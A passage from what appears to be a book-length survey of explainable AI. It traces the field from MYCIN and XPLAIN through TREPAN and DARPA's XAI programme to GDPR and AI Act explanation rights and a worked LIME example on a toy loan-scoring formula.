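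Some rules need little further explanation, such as Clancey's example, "If the patient is male, then the patient is not pregnant." Rules that rest on a causal process need much more, and Clancey reports that physicians often failed to explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct. Clancey later suggested that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would be a more accurate label for the listing of MYCIN's rules.

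Swartout (1983) came to a similar conclusion in *XPLAIN* from a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to a poisonous one. In 1979 Swartout asked medical students and fellows to use the program and ask their questions aloud. Some asked how the program calculated a figure. Others did not understand one of its questions, such as whether a patient's kidney function counted as "stable" if it was abnormal but not changing. Others wanted a justification. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, and Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

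A program that translates its own code into English can answer questions about its method but not about the reasons for it. Swartout compares it to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The program's designers knew the reasons but didn't put them into the code, because the program ran correctly without that information.

To remedy this, Swartout had a second program write the first one and record its work. This "automatic programmer" started from general goals and drew on two stores of knowledge. One held medical facts, for example that digitalis and low potassium both make it more likely that the wrong part of the heart will set its rhythm. The other held methods, such as how to adjust a dose for an unusually sensitive patient. The record of how the automatic programmer combined these facts and methods served as the justification. XPLAIN could explain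 why low potassium called for less digitalis, but it still could not help users who misunderstood a question.

This solution works only if a system's design involved reasons that someone can write down. A learning process sets a neural network's weights step by step to lower a loss, and a complete record of those steps would contain nothing like Swartout's medical facts.

### Rules extracted from neural networks

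By the mid-1990s, researchers had made enough attempts to turn trained neural networks into readable rules to warrant a survey. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) warned that people might never realise the full potential of networks without "some form of explanation capability". In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun likewise presented if-then rules as an answer to critics who found networks hard to understand.

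Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, treated explanation as a second learning problem. Their algorithm, TREPAN, grows a decision tree that imitates a trained network without looking at the network's weights. It sends inputs to the network and uses the outputs as the correct answers. An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of examples near the bottom of the tree, because each question in the tree splits them into smaller groups. TREPAN can generate new inputs as needed, and in the experiments it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question.

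TREPAN decides where to extend the tree by scoring each open branch n:

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)).

reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the branch, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. Suppose 30% of inputs reach one branch, and the tree agrees with the network on 80% of them. That branch scores 0.3 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.06. If 5% of inputs reach another branch and the tree agrees with the network on half of them, that branch scores 0.05 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.025, so TREPAN works on the 30% branch first. Craven and Shavlik stopped every tree at 15 questions to keep it readable.

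They compared TREPAN's trees with the networks and with trees that a standard program, C4.5, learned directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a kind of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
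| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, they averaged 10 questions, against 155 for C4.5, though one TREPAN question could combine several conditions, such as "at least two of these three".

The last column shows how often the tree and the network agreed, which MYCIN's designers had no need to measure. TREPAN's explanation is a separate model, which can differ from the one it is supposed to explain. On promoters, the tree and the network disagreed about one sequence in seven, and the tree could not explain the network's output for those sequences because it gave a different one. Even where they agreed, they might have relied on different features, as the two horse classifiers did. Craven and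 Shavlik also did not test whether people understood the trees. They counted questions and symbols and assumed that small trees were comprehensible.

### A name from an Army training game

Later authors usually credit the term "explainable AI" to van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*. The system was part of Full Spectrum Command, a computer game for training US Army officers. The player commands about 120 simulated soldiers in a town, and the software breaks each order into smaller tasks. For example, an order to clear a building becomes one task to secure the perimeter and another to assault the building. The software then divides the assault by floor, then by room, and finally into movements of individual soldiers.

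After a mission, the player can replay it, click on a soldier and choose from a menu of questions about what the soldier's platoon was doing. Van Lent and colleagues thought players needed this because complicated behaviour makes it hard to see what an order has achieved. Players might conclude that their orders made no difference, or blame the software for their own mistakes.

People had written the hierarchy of tasks by hand, so the explanation problem was like MYCIN's, and the paper names MYCIN as a forerunner. The same institute kept using the abbreviation XAI for this type of software. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, Lane, Core and colleagues describe a tool that lets simulated characters answer questions about their activities. The researchers planned to combine it with an automated tutor. None of this work concerned models that had learned from data.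 The term became common for explaining such models only after DARPA adopted it.

### Why the subject revived in the 2010s

DARPA's 2016 call for research proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes the problem of explainability as partly "the result of AI's success". Early AI systems could print their reasoning, but they cost too much to build and often failed in situations more complicated than their authors had planned for. Researchers got better results with methods that construct their own internal representation of the world from data, such as deep learning, but these methods were harder to explain.

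Organisations were also starting to use such models for decisions that mattered to people. McGill University's *A new research trend?* (2016), a notice about DARPA's call, mentions software that might decide whether someone gets a bank loan or whether anyone reads their job application, as well as missiles and drones. In the same year the European Union adopted a data protection law with new rules on automated decisions, which gave companies a legal reason to take an interest in explainable AI.

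The press took up the subject in 2017. David Gunning, who managed DARPA's explainable AI programme, collected more than a dozen headlines from that year in his progress slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), including "The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI". Several of the articles were about the DARPA programme itself, so the number of headlines overstates the evidence for independent public demand.

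DARPA's programme brought money and a common name to research that was already under way. Bach and colleagues had published their study of image classifiers in 2015, and Lipton's paper on interpretability had appeared in 2016. In its call, DARPA itself referred to recent methods for visualising the layers of a network and for explaining any classifier by querying it.

### DARPA's programme

DARPA formulated its Explainable AI programme in 2015, invited proposals in August 2016 and ran the programme from May 2017 to 2021. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha report that the agency defines an explainable system as one that gives its user the reasons for its outputs, shows what it does well and badly, and lets the user anticipate its future behaviour. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands did only the first of these.

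The agency considered the words "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent" but chose "explainable". Gunning and Aha say that the choice reflected the aim of making systems understandable through effective explanations, and an interest in the psychology of how people explain things to one another. A model that an engineer could read would not have been enough, because someone also had to design the explanation and test whether it worked.

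The programme was aimed at an "end user", someone who relies on a system's output to do a job. This could be an intelligence analyst who needs to know why software has flagged an activity for investigation, or an operator deciding whether to trust an autonomous vehicle with a mission. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) specifies that the end user knows the subject matter but is not an expert in machine learning. Developers did not have to adapt explanations to users with different levels of knowledge, and an explanation did not have to persuade the user that it was correct. The refused loan applicant, by contrast, doesn't operate the bank's system and may want to challenge it.

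#### Three technical strategies

DARPA suggested three ways of making learned models explainable, while leaving room for others. "Deep explanation" meant changing deep learning so that a network learned features people could recognise or included a component that generated explanations. One idea was to train a second network to write a sentence explaining the first one's output, much as other networks already captioned photographs. In an example from Gunning's slides, the explanation is that a bird is a downy woodpecker because it is black and white with a red spot on its crown. Such a sentence can correctly describe woodpeckers without giving the reason for the classifier's decision.

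DARPA sought "interpretable models", which were alternatives to ordinary deep learning with a more readable structure, such as short lists of rules or models of cause and effect. "Model induction" meant experimenting on a finished model from outside to derive an approximate one that people could understand, as TREPAN had done. DARPA also proposed using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with faithfulness because a plausible story about a decision may be false.

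The agency illustrated its hopes with a chart that plotted learning techniques by performance and explainability. Deep learning was high on performance and low on explainability, and decision trees were the reverse. The chart became a familiar picture of the field, but it contained no measurements. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, slides for a briefing of prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) marked the explainability axis "notional", and Gunning and Aha later called the whole graph notional. The 2016 call states that there *is* an inherent tension between performance and explainability, while Gunning and Aha write that there *seems* to be one. Whether people must give up accuracy for interpretability is still in dispute.

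#### Twelve teams

DARPA chose eleven teams to build systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. At the 2016 briefing, Gunning had expected each development team to cost between $800,000 and $2 million a year. At that rate, eleven teams would cost roughly $35 million to $88 million over four years.

Each development team had to supply a model and an interface that presented explanations to the user. The teams worked on data analytics, autonomy or both. In data analytics, a system classifies events in large collections of video, images and text, and an analyst decides which results to pursue. In autonomy, a system learns to carry out missions in a simulator, usually by trial and error, and an operator decides which future tasks to give it.

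| Lead organisation | Problem area | Approach to the model | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Both | Networks built from modules, or extra networks that describe hidden units | Explanations taken directly from the model, and others chosen to suit the user's beliefs |
| Charles River Analytics | Both | A causal model derived from experiments on the trained model | A narrative |
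| University of California, Los Angeles | Both | Neural networks combined with grammars and logic | Explanations in terms of concepts, causes and goals |
| Oregon State University | Autonomy | Deep learning inside adaptive programs | Pictures and text for test pilots |
| PARC | Autonomy | A model of human cognition on top of neural networks | An interactive display that also lets pilots train the system |
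| Carnegie Mellon University | Autonomy | New methods of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Interactive explanations |
| SRI International | Data analytics | Networks that indicate which evidence they use | Displayed evidence and written justifications |
| Raytheon BBN | Data analytics | Meaningful labels for units in a network | Arguments, highlighted data, similar cases and rejected alternatives |
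| University of Texas at Dallas | Data analytics | Probabilistic logic, without deep learning | A model that the user can explore and correct |
| Texas A&M University | Data analytics | Simple models that mimic a deep network | Heat maps and groups of topics |
| Rutgers University | Data analytics | Model induction | Well-chosen examples from the training data |

The approaches offered different kinds of explanation. The Rutgers system would explain why it had classified a face as angry by showing similar and dissimilar training pictures, but the user would have to guess which similarity mattered. Charles River Analytics looked inside a trained model for concepts that a user would recognise, then ran the model with and without each concept to measure its effect. This tests whether the model relies on a concept, much as cutting the copyright tag out of a photograph did.

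The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition led the psychology team. Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists its members, including the psychologists Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller. Clancey was also a member, more than 40 years after he started work on MYCIN's explanations. The team reviewed what philosophers and psychologists had written about explanation, and proposed a chain of effects that researchers could measure one by one. A good explanation should satisfy the user and improve the user's mental model, which is the user's idea of how the system works. A better mental model should help the user perform the task and judge when to trust the system.

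#### The planned experiments

DARPA insisted on experiments with people because it believed no automatic score could show whether an explanation helped its user. In the first 18 months, each team chose its own test problems. According to the 2016 plan, the teams would spend the next 30 months on common problems set by a government evaluator. The Naval Research Laboratory took that role. By 2019, the developers were also helping to choose the common problems.

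Gunning and Aha describe four experimental conditions:

- Without explanation: people use the new system, but it gives them no explanations.
- With explanation: the same system explains every recommendation, decision and action.
- Partial explanation: the system gives incomplete explanations, so that researchers can assess particular features of them.
- Control: people do the task with a leading system that was not built to be explainable.

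Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanations, because both use the same model. The control condition addresses the risk that developers made the model less accurate in order to make it explainable. Users might then do better with its explanations than without them, but still worse than with an ordinary system. The teams began their first formal evaluations in the autumn of 2018.

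The plan measured whether users were satisfied, understood the system, did the task well and trusted the system to the right degree. It had no separate measure of faithfulness. Asking users to predict what a system will do next can expose a false explanation, but only if the explanation leads them to predict wrongly.

### Workshops and conferences

In August 2017, three months after the programme began, researchers held a workshop on explainable AI in Melbourne at IJCAI, a long-established general AI conference. Gunning and Aha mention other workshops at conferences on machine learning and on human-computer interaction. The conference now called FAccT, for "fairness, accountability and transparency", first met in New York in February 2018. It covers more than explainable AI and brings computer scientists together with lawyers and social scientists who study the effects of automated decisions.

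Explainable AI got a dedicated international conference in July 2023, when the first World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence met in Lisbon. It met again in Valletta in 2024 and Istanbul in 2025, and the organisers scheduled the fourth edition for Fortaleza, Brazil, in July 2026.

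## Who needs explanations, and for what purposes?

DARPA designed its programme for people who rely on a system's output to do a job. A bank's lending system also involves engineers who maintain it, applicants affected by its decisions, and regulators who check whether the bank obeys the law. These groups want explanations for different reasons.

| Aim | Person served | Typical question | What would count as success |
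|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Developer | Why does the model do badly on these cases? | The developer finds the cause and can correct it |
| Deciding when to rely on an output | Operator, such as a loan officer or doctor | Is this output likely to be right? | The operator accepts good outputs and overrules bad ones |
| Contesting a decision | Person affected | Which facts about me counted, and were they correct? | The person can tell whether there is something to challenge, and can challenge it |
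| Checking compliance | Auditor or regulator | Does the system treat people as the law requires? | The auditor detects violations, including hidden ones |
| Learning about the world | Scientist | What pattern has the model found, and is it real? | The scientist gets a hypothesis that holds up without the model |

Developers want help with more than obvious errors. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports on about twenty interviews with data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation methods. Most struggled to find out why a model performed badly on certain inputs. One wondered whether a model might perform as well with five of its 60 input features as with all of them. Several worried about drift, where incoming data gradually stop resembling the training data. One organisation could already measure how far each feature had drifted,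 but wanted to know which drifting features affected the model.

In the financial companies, internal risk and legal teams had to review every model. The data scientists hoped explanations would help these reviewers judge whether a model was sound. They wanted, for example, to change an input slightly and see how much the output changed, since a large change can indicate an unstable model.

Auditors often need to compare many decisions. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Zednik (2019) imagines a lending system that has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk. If such a system used home addresses as a stand-in for birthplace, each refused applicant might receive a true explanation that mentioned only an address. An auditor would detect the discrimination only by comparing hundreds of applicants.

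Applicants, by contrast, care about their own case. The bank may have used a wrong income figure or a factor it had no right to use. An explanation can succeed even if the applicant concludes from it that the bank was right. Zednik also includes earlier borrowers whose records the bank used to train the model. Even if they never apply for another loan, they may want to know what information the bank holds about them.

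Scientists care about a model mainly for what they can learn from it about something else. Deep Patient, for example, seems partly to track which tests doctors ordered. A developer could act on that discovery at once, but a medical researcher would learn little from it about the diseases.

### Raising trust and matching it to reliability

Much of the literature describes trust as the operator's aim. Zednik, for example, lists people's reluctance to trust machines they don't understand among the practical drawbacks of opacity. But more trust is an improvement only where the system is trustworthy.

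Suppose a loan officer working alone judges 80% of applications correctly, for salaried and self-employed applicants alike. The bank's model is right about 90% of salaried applicants but only 60% of self-employed ones, who make up a fifth of all applicants. If the officer always follows the model, 84% of decisions will be right (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%). If the officer follows it only for salaried applicants, 88% will be right. Now suppose the officer has been following it only for salaried applicants, and persuasive explanations lead the officer to follow it for everyone. The officer trusts the model more, but the share of correct decisions falls from 88% to 84%.

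A questionnaire that asks users whether they trust a system more after an explanation can't show that the explanation worked, because an explanation should sometimes make them trust the system less. Anyone who saw the heatmap highlighting the copyright tag had good reason to doubt the horse classifier, even though its test score was still high.

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that there is no simple correlation between explanation and trust. A user may not trust even a reliable model with a clear explanation, because trusting an output means deciding to act on it, and that decision depends partly on the user's goals, resources and aversion to risk. A large bank can absorb a few defaults that would ruin a small lender, so their loan officers could read the same explanation and reasonably act differently. The calculation above ignores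 this because it treats every mistake as equally harmful, but how far someone should rely on a model depends on the consequences of its errors for them as well as its accuracy.

### Four questions about one system

Zednik treats opacity as a relation between a system and a person. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had defined a system as opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the things the person could cite to explain an output, which might be the weights in a network, categories the network has learned, or facts about borrowers. A bank teller who doesn't know that the software requires dates of birth as YYYYMMDD faces a kind of opacity that a one-page manual would remove. An engineer, however, can have every parameter and still not know how to improve the model.

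To work out which facts each person needs, Zednik borrows from David Marr, who studied vision and argued in 1982 that scientists should explain systems such as human sight at several levels. Zednik draws four questions from Marr's account:

- What does the system do? The answer describes its function f from inputs to outputs. The loan formula discussed earlier, for instance, gives 0.2 to an applicant with neither a high income nor a clean credit history. People who enter data and pass on the scores mainly need this.
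- Why does it do that? Zednik uses "why" in a special sense. The answer shows that f tracks a regularity f′ in the world, such as a link between low income and missed repayments. Zednik thinks this is what loan officers, auditors, applicants and earlier borrowers mostly need.
- How does it get from input to output? The answer describes the intermediate states s₁, …, sₙ. A network might sort applicants into categories that nobody chose, roughly like the character trait "foolhardy", and estimate risk from those. Developers need to know about such categories if they want to change the model's behaviour.
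- Where does this happen? The answer names physical components. It matters to hardware engineers, and sometimes to applicants who want to know which country's laws cover their data.

Two systems can reach the same answer by different methods. Zednik describes a study in which Hupkes and colleagues trained networks to evaluate expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). One method is to work out the brackets first: 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. Another is to keep a running total from left to right, flipping signs where the brackets require it: 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1. Just after reading the 3, a network using the first method should hold −1, while one using the second should hold 6. The researchers trained additional networks to read such intermediate values from the main network's internal activity, and found that the activity fitted the running total better.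 This finding might help a developer trying to correct errors in long expressions, but it is of no use to someone who only wants the answer.

On Zednik's account, many of the people around a lending system need to know about the environment in which it learned and now operates, not about its inner workings. This is convincing for an auditor who suspects that the model has picked up an old prejudice from the bank's records, but less convincing for applicants. An applicant who asks whether €3,000 less debt would have changed the result is asking about f itself, and Zednik assigns questions about f mainly to operators. Räz's point that the best explanation of a refusal may have to draw on the model's inner workings also counts against dividing the questions strictly between groups.

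Zednik matches questions to roles by reasoning about examples, without evidence from people in those roles, and sets aside differences between individuals in the same role. The scheme is still useful when someone makes a vague demand for transparency, because applying it requires them to say which facts they lack.

### Understanding as the shared goal

People who ask such different questions may all want understanding. Páez argues that explanations are meant to make a model or decision understandable to someone, so researchers need an account of understanding before they can say what their explanations should achieve. Páez distinguishes understanding why a model made one decision from understanding the model as a whole, and treats them as two levels of the same type of understanding.

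Philosophers of science have usually held that a scientific explanation must be true. Otherwise Ptolemy's theory, in which the Sun circles the Earth, would count as an explanation of what we see in the sky. Páez thinks that explanations of a deep network's particular decisions can't meet this standard, because nobody can trace those decisions along causal paths through its layers. The standard for understanding is lower, since scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are literally false, which the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "felicitous falsehoods". In Páez's view, a simple model that approximates a network can similarly help people understand it without being entirely faithful. Páez concludes that people need such an approximation before they can understand single decisions.

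The argument is also about audiences. A physics student can expect to eventually master the best explanations in the subject. A doctor or parole officer who uses a model isn't going to become a computer scientist, so an explanation has to suit what they already know and what they want to do. Páez agrees with Miller and colleagues that many AI researchers build explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users.

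The comparison with idealised models works only if people know where the approximation fails. A metro map distorts distances, which doesn't matter to a passenger counting stops but misleads someone deciding whether to walk. A simple model that agrees with the bank's model on 95% of applicants may give a manager a fair picture of the lending policy, but it would give a refused applicant among the other 5% a false account of their refusal. How inaccurate an explanation can acceptably be depends on what someone wants to do with it, and a person contesting a decision needs one with very little inaccuracy.

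Páez also mentions the randomness in training and evaluating networks as a reason true explanations are out of reach. This conflates prediction opacity with learning opacity. Chance affects which parameters a network learns, but once those parameters are fixed, an ordinary classifier always gives the same output for the same input.

### When an explanation invites gaming

An explanation can help an applicant and still damage the system it explains. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for a loan, and 800 of them would repay it. The bank's model approves everyone who has at least €1,000 in their account on the day they apply, and no one else, because people who repay usually have that much. It approves 600 of the 800 who would repay and 40 of the 200 who would not, so about 6% of the bank's 640 loans go bad.

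The bank refuses the other 360 people and truthfully tells each of them that a balance of €1,000 would have changed the result. Suppose half of the reliable applicants and half of the unreliable ones borrow the money from a friend for a day and apply again. The bank now approves 100 more people who will repay and 80 more who will not. The explanation has helped 100 people whom the model had wrongly turned down, but 120 of the bank's 820 loans, about 15%, now go bad. The balance has become a weaker sign of careful habits, because some applicants raised it only after the bank told them it would change the result.

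This conflict need not arise if the bank tells an applicant to pay off €3,000 of debt. People with less debt are more likely to repay a new loan, so the bank gains when applicants follow the advice. The conflict arises when applicants can change an input without changing what the bank is trying to predict. The bank could reduce the conflict by using the average balance over a year, which is harder to fake. It could also name the factor and keep the threshold secret, but then an honest applicant would not know how much to save.

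Zednik notes that a heatmap can help an operator find a mistake, such as a wrongly formatted date of birth, and can also help a hacker make changes that a person would hardly notice but that completely alter the output. Bhatt and colleagues heard from companies that feared that explanations might let outsiders reconstruct private information from the model.

### Who received explanations in 2019

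Besides the twenty data scientists who had no explanation tools, Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about thirty people at roughly twenty organisations about explanations in practice. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies, universities and civil society organisations. About half of the interviewees were research scientists or engineers, a third were executives, and the rest were professors who had advised companies. The interviews lasted between 30 minutes and two hours and covered which kinds of explanation an organisation used, who received them and in what setting. The researchers concentrated on local explanations, since these usually matter most to the people a system serves, and none of the interviewees reported using global ones in a deployed system.

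Explanations went overwhelmingly to machine learning engineers, who used them to check and debug models before release. The study lists eight selected uses:

| Purpose of the model | Type of explanation | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting loan repayment | Feature importance | Loan officers |
| Assessing insurance risk | Feature importance | Risk analysts |
| Finding malicious reviews | Feature importance | Content moderators |
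| Distributing cash | Feature importance | Engineers |
| Detecting smiles | Feature importance | Engineers |
| Judging the sentiment of text | Feature importance | Quality assurance engineers |
| Medicare access | Counterfactual explanation | Engineers |
| Detecting objects in content | Small changes meant to mislead the model | Quality assurance engineers |

Feature importance is another name for feature attribution. Five of the eight explanations went to engineers and three to specialists who worked with the outputs. None went to a borrower, a patient or anyone else the system assessed.

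The interviewees gave several reasons. Some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited. Counterfactual explanations could describe people who couldn't exist, and many methods avoided this only by crude approximation. Many organisations had never decided what they wanted explanations for. One research scientist said senior managers strongly promoted explainability, though it sometimes became a formality.

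Organisations also tended to treat expert judgement as the correct answer, and were reluctant to show customers an explanation that differed from what an experienced loan officer would have said. Agreement with experts is a poor test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. The model may rely on an accidental correlation that no expert would mention, and an accurate explanation should then differ from the expert's. Engineers sensibly used such differences to find faults, but a company that shows customers only the explanations its experts agree with will hide the cases in which the model went wrong.

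The study is small, and since most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, it probably overrepresents those that already cared about responsible AI. It does not report exactly how many organisations explained anything to customers. It also predates the current generation of language models and the European court ruling discussed below. But its main finding matched what practitioners believed at the time. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), which grew out of a day-long workshop with academics, policymakers and people from industry, opens by stating that explainable machine learning was not yet providing transparency to outsiders.

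### What the law requires

European and American laws give some people a right to an explanation of particular decisions, so companies don't always get to choose who receives one. None of these laws requires anyone to explain why machine learning works.

#### The "logic involved" in the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that software makes about them without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. People are also entitled to information about the significance and likely consequences of these decisions.

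For years, scholars disagreed about what this meant. Some thought it gave people a right to an explanation of their own case, while others doubted that the regulation contained such a right. Zednik noted in 2019 that the meaning of "logic" was still unclear and suggested that it should refer to learned regularities in the world, such as the link between low income and default.

The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this in a ruling on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case, reports that the customer's credit score was good. An Austrian court had already found that the agency broke the law by failing to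 give meaningful information about the logic involved. The court that had to enforce that decision asked the Court of Justice what exactly the agency must do.

According to the Court of Justice's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. In the judgment, the court also rejects a detailed description of every step for the same reason.

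This duty is to explain one decision. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), quotes the judgment as requiring the company to explain how it obtained the result of the "actual" profiling. A general description of credit scoring wouldn't meet that standard, but the company doesn't have to make its whole model understandable. Zednik expected that applicants could learn which factors counted but not how the system calculated the outcome, and the ruling goes further than that. An explanation of how the result would change with different data describes part of the function f.

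Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court of Justice ruled that national laws cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A company that wants to withhold information must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. A bank worried about applicants gaming its system could argue that its exact thresholds are trade secrets, but the authority or court would decide whether it could withhold them.

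#### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Article 86, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives this right to people affected by a decision that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses listed in the act's Annex III, including assessing people's creditworthiness, but not critical infrastructure.

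The organisation that uses the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The explanation is again of a single decision, but it has to cover the deployed system as well as the model. If a loan officer saw a risk score of 0.794 and then refused a loan, the bank would have to explain what part the score played in the refusal.

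Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC infers that the GDPR right takes precedence whenever it applies. Article 86 is therefore likely to add protection mainly for decisions that a person made with the help of an AI system, which the GDPR right often doesn't cover.

As the law is worded, the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, the act's general date of application. In July 2026, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed parts of the act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date did not move.

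However, the right applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk have been postponed until 2 December 2027. It is unclear how much anyone can use Article 86 before then. Many older systems may stay outside the act even after that date, because the amended Article 111 covers operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the rules apply only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. A private bank that keeps its existing model unchanged could therefore fall outside Article 86 for years. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

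BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, wants the explanations to be detailed enough for people to recognise possible breaches of the law, such as biased data or missing human oversight. It also wants companies to provide them without being asked. These recommendations go well beyond the text of the article. In June 2026, *A view from Brussels*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that the European Commission and the EU's data protection board were still preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact.

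#### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons. Telling applicants that their score was too low isn't enough. According to the official commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system must name factors that the system scored, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with creditworthiness. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

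This duty also concerns a single decision, but it requires less than the European ruling. An applicant who is told only that "length of residence" counted doesn't know how much longer they would have needed to live at the same address.

The commentary also suggests ways to choose the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of applicants who only just passed, and to report the factors with the largest shortfalls. This is easy if the points for each factor don't depend on the other factors. In the earlier loan formula, however, 0.2 of the score goes only to applicants who have both a high income and a clean credit history. The bank would have to decide how to divide that 0.2 between income and credit history before it could rank its reasons.

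## How is a particular decision explained, and is the explanation true of the system?

Three common methods can explain the toy bank's refusal without anyone reading its formula, score = 0.2 + 0.3I + 0.1H + 0.2IH, because they need only the scores it produces. The refused applicant, who has neither a high income (I) nor a clean credit history (H), scores 0.2. An applicant with only a clean history scores 0.3, one with only a high income scores 0.5, and one with both scores 0.8. Approval requires a score of 0.6. All three methods use these scores correctly, but they give the applicant different impressions.

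### A linear copy of the model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to a complicated model's behaviour around one input:

1. It describes the input in parts that people recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of a photograph.
2. It makes many variants of the input by removing parts at random.
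3. It sends each variant to the model and records the output.
4. It gives each variant the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the variant's distance from the original input and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. It selects a small number of parts and fits a linear formula to the weighted results. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation.

The toy bank has only four kinds of applicant, so LIME would not need random samples. In the simplest version, all four count equally. A high income adds 0.3 for people without a clean history and 0.5 for people with one, which averages 0.4. A clean history adds 0.1 or 0.3, which averages 0.2. The best linear fit is

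0.15 + 0.4I + 0.2H.

It gives scores of 0.15, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75, where the bank gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Each score is off by 0.05, but all four decisions match the bank's, because only the last score in each set clears the threshold.

The applicant learns from this that income counts about twice as much as credit history. The surrogate omits the bonus for having both a high income and a clean history. It also assigns a high income 0.4, which is wrong for everyone, since the true figure is 0.3 for this applicant and 0.5 for anyone with a clean history.

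LIME would normally give more weight to cases close to the applicant. If each difference from the applicant divides a case's weight by four, the fit becomes 0.192 + 0.34I + 0.14H, which is almost exact for the applicant but gives 0.672 instead of 0.8 for someone with both advantages. The bank's model is the same, but the coefficient on income has dropped from 0.4 to 0.34 because of a setting that the person running LIME chose.

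Random sampling, used when there are too many variants to try them all, adds another source of variation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this uncertainty in LIME and warns against overlooking it.

LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe where the method fails. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", removing patches won't reveal the reason, because the colour covers the whole image. If a model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no linear formula that fits. They suggest measuring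 how well the surrogate fits the sampled variants and showing users the result.

### Dividing the score between the inputs

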